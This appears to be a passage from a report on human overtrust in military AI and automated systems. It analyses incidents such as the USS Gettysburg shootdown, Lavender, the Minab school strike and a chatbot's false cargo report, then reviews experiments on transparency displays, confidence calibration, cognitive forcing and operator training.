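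Of the six cases, the Tornado is the clearest example of too much trust. But the crew's instructors had taught them to trust the machine, and their experience gave them little reason to doubt it. Calling them complacent would blame three or four soldiers for a judgement that their army had made.

### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit a jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles.

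Two systems should have prevented the shootdown. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Link 16 is a data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which summarises the Navy's investigation, reports that people standing watch at the time did not know that IFF was down. Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, quotes the investigators as saying the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

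That belief changes how a crew should interpret an unanswered IFF query. Suppose a working IFF gets an answer from 95 per cent of friendly aircraft and never from a missile, and that one unidentified track in five is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. An unanswered query then raises the probability of a missile from 20 per cent to 83 per cent. If IFF is down, no query is ever answered, so the probability stays at 20 per cent, but the crew would see the same blank on the screen.

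People's mistakes made the blank more convincing. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's strikes on Yemen. According to Seck, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and someone had tagged the two returning jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems with its own radar.

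People received information that contradicted the identification but did not act on it in time. A military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly markings on a track that others had called a missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a halt but gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes.

The Navy removed the cruiser's captain from command in January 2025 and held him responsible in the investigation it published that December. The investigators judged that his decision to fire was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but found that people at many levels could have prevented it. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software fault affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. The public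 version leaves out many of the investigators' conclusions, so the full division of blame remains unknown.

Overtrust contributed here, but the crew trusted the equipment at the wrong moment rather than in general. Several of the ship's watchstanders told investigators that IFF failed often. The crew lacked temporal specificity, Lee and See's term for trust that adjusts as a system changes from hour to hour. Better judgement could only partly have given the operators this, because they also needed someone to tell them that the system was down.

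### Lavender's target lists

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an account of Lavender, the Israeli system that ranks people as suspected militants. The account relies on interviews with six intelligence officers, who said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza the army let staff treat Lavender's output almost as an order. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The check mainly confirmed that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in fighting roles. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp" and its report that Lavender was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

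The Israeli army disputes this. In 2024 it denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria.

The dispute is as much about what happened before the 20 seconds as about the 20 seconds themselves. A brief final approval would be a formality if analysts had already spent hours on a target, but if it was the only human check, it could have caught almost no kinds of error. Listening for a man's voice might reveal that a target's phone had passed to a woman, but not that it had passed to his brother. The army has not published records of how long officers spent on targets or how many they rejected, and no public inquiry has tested either account.

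Even if the officers' account is accurate, the failure may not have been overtrust. They said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results, found about 90 per cent correct and authorised its use on that basis. If officers expected that accuracy, their trust would have been calibrated, and the fault would lie in the decision that 90 per cent was enough.

Under the threshold formula from the second section, attacking at 90 per cent makes sense only if killing a person wrongly identified as a fighter is at most nine times as bad as letting a fighter go. That comparison leaves out anyone else in the building. The 90 per cent figure also depends on whom the army counted as a militant. One of +972's sources said the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A system can reproduce such labels perfectly and still select people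 whom it is illegal to attack.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. In *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Most reported death tolls exceed 150, and Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, opposite a naval base that was probably the intended target.

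The official target record was years out of date. By 2017 walls and separate entrances apparently divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, explains that this tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

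Errors of this kind also happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, and the databases that should have prevented the strike still listed the embassy at its old address. The question about Minab is whether Maven, the system US forces used to prepare targets, made people less likely to notice a mistake already in the records.

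A September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, offers some evidence that misplaced trust contributed to a US strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises the findings. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had previously taken hours. Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

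If that account is right, the mistake was about what the software could do. Someone may correctly trust Maven to gather records and match targets with weapons, but wrongly assume that it also checks whether those records are current. They would then take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This omission error resembles the Gettysburg crew's reading of a silent IFF.

The newsletter's headline overstates its contents. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with outdated intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of the Pentagon's civilian harm staff reviewed the site before the strike.

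Other reports suggest that some US personnel knew the data was unreliable. Sgourdou (2026), in HuffPost Greece, relays a CNN report that they ignored warnings about old information in the database. Acting on such data would be a failure of care or command, and more accurate beliefs about Maven would not have prevented it. Commanders can also order target vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but doctrine makes it optional, according to The Decoder. Nobody has said publicly whether the Minab target was vetted. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, though he also described targeting as a career field in long decline.

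Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Such a check was therefore possible, and Maven had lacked it or had a less thorough one, but this does not show that the old software malfunctioned. Officers may also come to rely on the new function, and would then need to know how many stale records it misses.

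The role of the language model inside Maven is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of the system and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for months, while a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. The Pentagon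 had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Until it does, every published statement about Maven's role comes from someone who may have an interest in the answer. Officers who approved the target have reason to blame the software, and the company that sells it has reason to blame the data. The evidence that the analyst's note went unread is stronger than the evidence for any claim about what Central Command's staff believed.

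### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials called the operation off. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The most detailed summary of their article is *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

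An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the claim look like ordinary analysis.

Accounts of how the error came to light differ. Schuler writes that officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits a Special Operations Command analyst with finding that AI had generated the report. Keating considers it unclear how the error was discovered. All three rely on CNN's article, so they are not independent. Schuler's version is the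 most specific. If it is correct, people caught the error by examining the evidence rather than by rereading the report.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description plausibly fits the analyst, who passed on a conclusion that the intelligence did not support. But CNN's sources do not appear to have said whether the analyst checked the answer and missed the fault or never checked it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

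If nothing in the report revealed that a chatbot had identified the cargo, the officers who read it, unlike the analyst, were not deciding whether to trust AI. They trusted the report because people had written and reviewed such documents for years. Even an officer who knows exactly how far to trust a chatbot can be misled in this way. Labelling the source of each claim would help, but CNN reported that US military and intelligence organisations use different tools and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying what AI generates.

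No official account of the incident is public. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The claims that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war" both come from one of CNN's four sources.

### What the cases share

In at least five of the cases, better information existed than the information on which people acted. The table sets out where it was.

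| Case | What people relied on | Where better information was | Was there too much trust in the machine? | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Spoken reports of a descending fighter | On the ship's own displays | No, the crew misread or misreported correct data | Navy investigation |
| Patriot, Tornado | The software's classification | In the aircraft's next change of course, and with other units | Yes, and training had encouraged it | British inquiry and Defense Science Board |
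| Gettysburg | Silence from a broken IFF | With those who knew of the fault, and in the strike group | Yes, at the moment of firing | Navy investigation |
| Lavender | A ranking of suspected militants | Not public | Disputed, and possibly a choice to accept known errors | Press interviews, which the army contests |
| Minab | An old entry in a database | In an unconnected intelligence tool and in satellite images | Possibly, if staff expected a warning | Press reports on an unreleased review |
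| Chinese ship | A report in standard format | In the underlying intelligence | Probably, by the analyst | CNN's unnamed sources |

The people who made the final decision mostly received a conclusion without the evidence that could have contradicted it. The Vincennes's captain heard "descending" but did not see the altitude figures. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship read a finished report. This fits the experiments, in which people deferred most to a machine when they could not examine the evidence themselves. The decision-makers' attitude to technology seems to have mattered less than the information they received.

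People were also misled by missing signals, which are harder for an officer to question than a wrong label. An IFF screen with no reply made an aircraft look hostile, and a target list with no warning made a target look safe to strike, because people assumed that a working check lay behind each.

All of these errors happened under time pressure, but for different reasons. The Patriot crew had about a minute because they thought a missile was coming. The school in Minab was a fixed building, and the military had had years to correct its record of the site. That attack moved fast because of an order to strike a very large number of targets at once. Although commanders who face incoming missiles cannot give their crews more time, those planning an opening bombardment can strike fewer targets on the first day or verify them earlier.

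Hindsight exaggerates some of these similarities. After a disaster, investigators look for the facts that should have prevented it, and in a large organisation someone has nearly always written down the right one. They do not count the many notes that wrongly described a military building as civilian, or the warnings that staff sensibly ignored. The 2019 note about Minab stands out because the school was later hit. We would need to know how many other notes were awaiting review, and how often they were right, to judge how easily an officer could have found and believed it.

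### Why failures cannot give a rate of overtrust

A list of failures shows how overtrust can kill people, but not how common overtrust is. Calculating a rate requires knowing how often a system gave wrong advice and how often people accepted it. Incident reports cover only some of the cases in which people accepted wrong advice and the result was too serious to hide.

Suppose two units each carry out ten wrongful strikes on the advice of an AI system. The first unit received 1,000 wrong recommendations and rejected 990, so it accepted 1 per cent of the bad advice. The second received 20 and rejected ten, so it accepted 50 per cent. Counting the wrongful strikes would not reveal this difference, or show that the first unit needs a better system while the second needs to check recommendations more carefully.

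Even if every failure involved the same behaviour, that behaviour may not have caused them. If analysts approved nine in ten recommendations without opening the evidence, and opening it never helped them catch a mistake, inquiries into ten bad strikes would still find about nine unchecked approvals. The proportion would be the same among good strikes, but nobody holds inquiries into those. Only a comparison of the two groups can show whether unchecked approval makes a strike more likely to be wrong.

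Too little trust is also harder to see in such records. When an officer rejects a correct warning and no attack follows, or a commander lets a real target go, there may be no wreckage and no inquiry. Near misses rarely become public, and outsiders know about the Chinese ship only because four people spoke to CNN. The selection of cases in this section is also biased, because journalists and researchers look for cases in which a machine was involved. Six cases of people ignoring good software would have been harder to find, even if such cases are more common.

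Dividing known errors by the total number of operations does not give a reliable error rate. US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran, and one of those strikes is a notorious error, but the rate cannot be put at one in 13,000 because nobody has publicly re-examined the others. The two Patriot shootdowns among 41,000 sorties are a more complete count, since an air force knows when it has lost an aircraft. But that figure measures only how often Patriot killed allied crews, and leaves out the false alarms that other Patriot crews recognised and ignored.

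An armed force could better estimate how often its strikes hit the wrong target by investigating a random sample of past strikes as thoroughly as it investigates disasters. If it examined 300 and found no such errors, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. To measure overtrust as well, it would have to record the recommendations that officers rejected and find out which were correct.

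## Does showing an AI system's reasoning or confidence help operators judge it?

In several of the incidents above, the decision-makers saw a conclusion without the evidence behind it. In experiments, showing people more information helps them accept good advice and decide faster, but does little to help them reject bad advice. Confidence figures have had mixed results, and they mislead when conditions change. Making people examine the evidence before they see the advice can reduce blind acceptance, but it takes effort and may lead them to reject good advice. Most participants in these experiments were students.

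### Three levels of transparency

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, divides what a system can show its user into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's goals and what it proposes to do. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the proposal. Level 3 adds what the system predicts will happen if the user accepts, and how uncertain that prediction is.

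Researchers at the University of Western Australia test these levels with a task they designed in consultation with Australian defence scientists. Participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles should search an area. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and the importance of each factor varies by mission. Hazards on a vehicle's route also change its scores on these factors. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and offers the other as Plan B.

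*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes an example mission in which the aid recommends a ground vehicle over an aircraft. At transparency Level 1, the user sees the recommendation and the weight of each factor. Level 2 adds that the ground vehicle is better on time and fuel, while the aircraft is harder to detect. Level 3 adds which hazards the aid considered and how much each changed a score.

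A user with the Level 3 display can check the aid's work against the map. If a hazard on the aircraft's route adds 14 minutes but the aid added only 10, the display shows the wrong number. If the aid overlooked the hazard, the hazard's symbol is missing from the graph. But the display gives no probability that the plan is right, so these experiments do not test the part of Level 3 that concerns uncertainty.

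### What fuller displays change

Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people, mostly students, 120 missions each. About half used an aid that was 65 per cent reliable, and the others used one that was 90 per cent reliable. Within each group, half saw Levels 1 and 2 and the other half saw all three levels.

With the partial display, users of the weak aid responded correctly to its good recommendations less often than users of the strong aid. The full display removed this difference. Across both aids, it raised the rate of correct responses to good recommendations from 88 to 94 per cent. It also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 to 13.5 seconds and slightly reduced participants' reported workload.

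Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency stopped people from rejecting good advice from the weak aid. But they counted a response as correct only if the participant both chose the right vehicle and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate, so some of the gain may have come from noticing harmless mistakes in its calculations.

The full display did not help people catch the strong aid's wrong plans, even though it contained everything they needed to find the mistakes. They rejected 65 per cent of those plans with the full display and 67 per cent with the partial one. Users of the weak aid rejected 76 per cent of its wrong plans with the full display.

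This is probably because people check a reliable aid less, as Lijo's model of document review predicts, and so don't use the extra detail. But the researchers did not track where participants looked, and some may have read the detail without understanding it.

Letting people choose between a fuller and a less detailed display made their decisions no more accurate than giving them either one throughout, in two experiments with 73 and 88 undergraduates. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that people might study the detail more closely if they had asked for it, using an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. When participants could choose, they picked the fuller display on only 41 per cent of missions, although it took no extra time to appear, and 33 of the 161 never picked it. In the first experiment, people chose it more often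 for missions they expected to be difficult, but not for missions on which a mistake would cost them more money.

Even the fixed full display had only a small effect in the first experiment. It raised acceptance of good advice from 88 to 92 per cent and did not increase rejection of bad advice. If the aid is right in 80 of 100 missions, operators would make about three more correct choices.

The team's pooled analysis of six of its own experiments is more favourable. On average, the fuller display helped people tell right plans from wrong ones, sped up their decisions, reduced their workload and raised their trust. But accuracy improved because people accepted more of the good advice. They rejected no more of the bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid.

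Such a display would therefore be most useful when staff ignore a good system, because more detail can overcome reluctance, as it did among the Israeli personnel. It offers much less protection where wrong advice is rare but disastrous.

### Displays for military pilots

Experienced military users may respond to extra information differently from students. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators in the four-task simulation that Ranes and colleagues used. Automation took over a task, or offered to, when the software estimated that the aviator had too much to do. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed that estimate and the thresholds that triggered the automation.

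Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and recommend hiding it by default, but their published figures do not clearly support this. The aviators rated their workload about the same with and without the panel. With it, they scored higher on average for multitasking efficiency (0.76 and 0.83, against 0.62 and 0.64) and for predicting what would happen next, but they understood the current state of their tasks better without it. The study shows that a panel can change how pilots work, but it does not establish which display is better.

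In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a University of Iowa study, Smith and Schnell (2026) tried to direct pilots' attention instead of explaining the automation to them. During live aerial manoeuvres, pilots divided their attention between combat tasks and monitoring an autonomous agent that appeared to fly the aircraft. With an attention calibration system, they performed better on the tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The extra trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the agent too little before. Their better performance on the combat tasks also does not show that they would have noticed the agent making a mistake.

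### Telling users about errors in advance

A navy could tell its operators how often the system is wrong instead of explaining each recommendation. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tried this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* with 70 people from a Canadian university, who looked for mines in sonar images. Half the images contained a mine. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as one.

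The aid was right on 83 per cent of images throughout, but the researchers varied which kind of mistake it made more often. On one setting, it raised a false alarm on 12 per cent of the images without a mine and missed 22 per cent of the mines. On the other, it raised false alarms on 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. Half the participants learned which setting was in use and its false alarm rate.

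Participants who knew the rate trusted the aid more and were about equally ready to report a mine on both of its settings, while uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid did. But knowing the rate did not make people significantly better at finding mines. After practice, participants were right 84 per cent of the time without the aid and 81 to 82 per cent with it, which was no better than the aid alone.

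The script's wording may have limited the benefit. It gave the false alarm rate as a share of "the trials", but the rate applied only to images without a mine. On the higher setting, participants heard that the rate was 24 per cent, when false alarms occurred on 12 per cent of all images.

An operator most needs to know the chance that an alarm is correct, as with the flagged aircraft in the second section. In the experiment, a rectangle marked a real mine 87 per cent of the time on the lower setting and 79 per cent on the higher one. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, as might happen on a real seabed, those figures would fall to about 6 and 4 per cent. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies should show users the chance that an alarm is correct, which a navy would have to update for each area it searched.

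Another approach is to explain what the system considers. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that their ship-steering aid took account of a rule to turn right and pass behind the other ship. When the aid correctly advised them to break this rule and turn left, the students followed its advice 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the earlier study. They followed its wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, down from 85 per cent. The researchers had also altered the aid itself, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

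### What a confidence figure has to get right

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the cases marked 80 per cent, about 80 per cent should be correct, and the same should hold for cases marked 60 or 95. Testers can measure the mismatch by sorting cases into groups with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group × gap between average confidence and actual accuracy)

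A confidence figure helps an analyst decide which images to check only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration alone does not ensure this. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst can't use that figure to choose between images.

A second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues shows that these properties do not always occur together. Half of its 56 students saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation to turn. The table compares those figures with the aid's actual record.

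| Difficulty of the mission | Confidence on screen | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 (58%) |

The confidence figures ranked the missions in the right order, but they varied by only 15 percentage points while the aid's accuracy varied by 42. The expected calibration error is about 10 points, using the midpoint of each range. A student who took the figures literally would have trusted the aid too little on easy missions and too much on hard ones.

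The figures made no detectable difference to how often students followed the aid, how safely they steered or how much they trusted it. Students who saw the figures accepted 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51 per cent among those who did not, but the group was so small that this gap could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, students followed the aid most on easy missions and least on hard ones, so the figures may have added little to what students could already see.

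### Changed conditions and language models

A calibrated confidence figure can become badly wrong even if the classifier works as before. Suppose engineers calibrate an air defence classifier when 20 per cent of tracks are hostile, and it marks a certain radar pattern as 80 per cent likely to be hostile. This means a hostile aircraft is 16 times as likely as a harmless one to produce that pattern. On a day when only 2 per cent of tracks are hostile, only about 25 per cent of tracks with that pattern are hostile, but the screen still shows 80 per cent. Deception is harder to correct for than a change in the share of hostile tracks, because nobody knows how often each pattern now comes from a hostile aircraft.

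Many models are poorly calibrated even without such changes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites 2017 research showing that modern neural networks, the type of model behind most image classifiers and language models, often make wrong predictions with high confidence.

With language models, it can also be unclear what a confidence figure refers to. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether claims were true or false, and calculated its certainty from the probabilities it assigned to those two words. This method works for a one-word verdict, but an intelligence summary may contain thirty statements, and operators cannot tell from a single figure of 85 per cent which of them are doubtful. Someone would have to score each statement and compare the scores with verified answers, even if the model already uses phrases such as "it is highly likely".

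Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used an F-16 simulator to study what can happen when a system's score is wrong. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A score from the combined sensors indicated whether each of five radar tracks was a real target or a decoy. Participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack, but they could check it by opening the readings from individual aircraft.

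When the scores were misleading, participants followed fewer recommendations but also identified fewer tracks correctly. They noticed that something was wrong but could not compensate for it. Their trust depended heavily on how a mission began. If the first three scores were right and the last two wrong, average trust was not significantly lower than in a mission where all five were right. If the first three were wrong, trust stayed low even though the last two were right. Participants learned the correct answer after each decision, which real pilots often would not. The training company CAE, which employs both researchers, paid for the study.

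With enough practice, people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence figures. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants became more accurate over time whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low, and even when the AI was less accurate at higher confidence. But this takes feedback, and what people learn becomes outdated if the system or the enemy changes.

### Do people use confidence figures well?

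Civilian experiments have produced mixed results on whether showing an AI's confidence improves decisions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing confidence levels significantly improved how well people's reliance on the AI matched its correctness, while written explanations did not. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews a study in which confidence figures helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve the decisions people and the AI made together. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

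Part of the explanation may be that people often reject too much advice. The same review cites research in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Exaggerated confidence can help if users would otherwise ignore a good system, but it would be dangerous in targeting, where it could make a doubtful strike appear to meet the threshold for attack.

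The AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's. Those whose self-confidence was a poor match for their accuracy tended to over-rely on the AI more and make less accurate joint decisions with it. An analyst who is good at reading radar images could therefore lose some of the confidence needed to overrule a classifier.

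Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the answer, and was 48.8 per cent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, so an officer who feels surer after reading an explanation has no good reason to think the decision has improved.

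### Making people think first

Designers can also change when people see the advice. *Cognitive forcing* designs interrupt quick acceptance and make a person think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A medical checklist, for example, may require a doctor to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. An intelligence analyst might have to classify a vehicle before seeing the software's label, or write down one reason the label could be wrong.

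Cognitive forcing designs have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment in which they reduced acceptance of wrong advice significantly more than ordinary explanations did, though people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

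Making people answer first can also cause them to stick to a wrong answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered before seeing the AI's answers and learned that it had been right about 76 per cent of the time. After seeing its answers, they got about half the questions right, far fewer than they could have expected by always following it. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it does not show how much of the shortfall came from answering first.

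A forcing design could reduce overreliance and still lower accuracy. After disagreeing with the aid, the air defence operator from the section on measurement accepted 80 per cent of its right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice, and classified 82 of 100 tracks correctly overall. Suppose a forcing design cuts these acceptance rates to 70 and 40 per cent. The operator now avoids two mistakes by rejecting wrong advice but makes three new ones by rejecting right advice, so the number of correct classifications falls to 81. The design could still be worthwhile if the two avoided mistakes were attacks on airliners and the three new ones were less serious.

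A less disruptive option is to put the evidence beside the advice and make it easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. An analyst can easily compare a label with the original image, but reading a long written justification may take more work than looking at the image.

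Warren and colleagues asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could click once to open the documents behind the verdict. They rated these documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and however certain it was. But they used the documents less when the AI also offered a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanation more. Because all participants had access to the documents, the experiment does not show how much the documents improved decisions.

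In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, answers with links to sources were associated with less overreliance, yet people opened at least one link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. All the sources had passed the researchers' checks. In an intelligence report, the mere presence of a link could make a false claim look sound.

Some designs present evidence for and against each possible answer, such as "missile launcher" and "water tanker", and leave the person to choose instead of recommending one. This could reveal that the favoured answer has weak support, but the person still depends on the software to find the evidence. An analyst who studies an image before its yellow box appears has the same problem if the software selected the images. The analyst may catch a wrong label, but will never see a launcher in an image that the software left out.

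## Can training, command practice and rules improve reliance?

Training can make people check an automated aid more carefully, especially if they see the aid fail while they are learning. It seems less effective at helping them notice what the aid has missed. Whether trained people keep checking depends largely on their commanders, who decide how much work each reviewer gets and who takes the blame for a mistake. The main military and international rules call for training and human judgement, but none specifies how much wrong advice operators should catch.

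### Seeing an aid fail

An analyst may learn in a course that a classifier does badly in snow, and can easily repeat this in an exam. It is hard to apply at work, though, because the yellow box around a vehicle looks the same whether the label is right or wrong. An analyst who has approved a wrong label in an exercise, and then found out what the vehicle really was, knows which detail showed that the label was wrong.

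Ordinary practice with a good aid provides little of this experience. If the aid is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a trainee who works through 50 cases has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no errors. The trainee would need about 150 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, so instructors have to plant errors.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants supervise a simulated industrial process while an aid diagnosed faults. During training, some encountered wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that the aid could be wrong. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked more of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, but still not all of them. Participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. This suggests that practice with failures reduces commission errors, but the experiment was too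 small to show it directly.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid, and some were first taught about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. The training probably helped only with commission errors because people can remember to check a recommendation when they see one, but have no cue to look for an event the aid has missed. Exercises for radar operators should therefore include hostile tracks that the aid fails to flag, as well as harmless ones that it flags.

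People can look at the evidence and still follow wrong advice. In experiments that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch published in 2012, some people followed wrong advice because they hadn't checked all the readings. Others saw the contradictory reading and discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in. An instructor who checks only whether trainees opened an image would miss the last two problems. Asking trainees to describe the image would reveal more.

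In the same experiments, failures affected people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. Planted errors are therefore effective but risky. A trainee who has seen an aid fail in ten of twenty exercises may reject good advice from the same aid in service, where it is right 95 per cent of the time. Instructors can reduce this risk by starting with a set of exercises that contains many errors, to teach trainees what errors look like, and then using a longer set with errors at the rate expected in service.

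Which errors instructors show trainees also matters. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, chose practice cases to represent an AI's strengths and weaknesses on a question-answering task. Not all the online workers drew the right lessons from these cases, but those who did performed better afterwards. Trainees may conclude that an aid fails on trucks when it actually fails on anything partly hidden, so instructors need to ask them what pattern they see.

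All of this evidence comes from civilians in short experiments. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, argues in an article for Modern War Institute that the Army must produce its own evidence at its combat training centres, where units fight realistic mock battles. He proposes varying stress, fatigue and pace, and comparing ways of presenting advice, such as ranked lists and confidence scores. One hypothesis he offers for testing is that a unit short of sleep might make many more errors with AI than a rested one.

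### What AI literacy courses change

AI literacy courses teach people in general terms how AI works and where it fails. The best evidence on how such lessons affect reliance comes from Chiang and Yin's *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022), a randomised experiment with members of the public. It varied whether people received a tutorial, whether the tutorial was interactive, and whether it covered machine learning in general or the model they would use.

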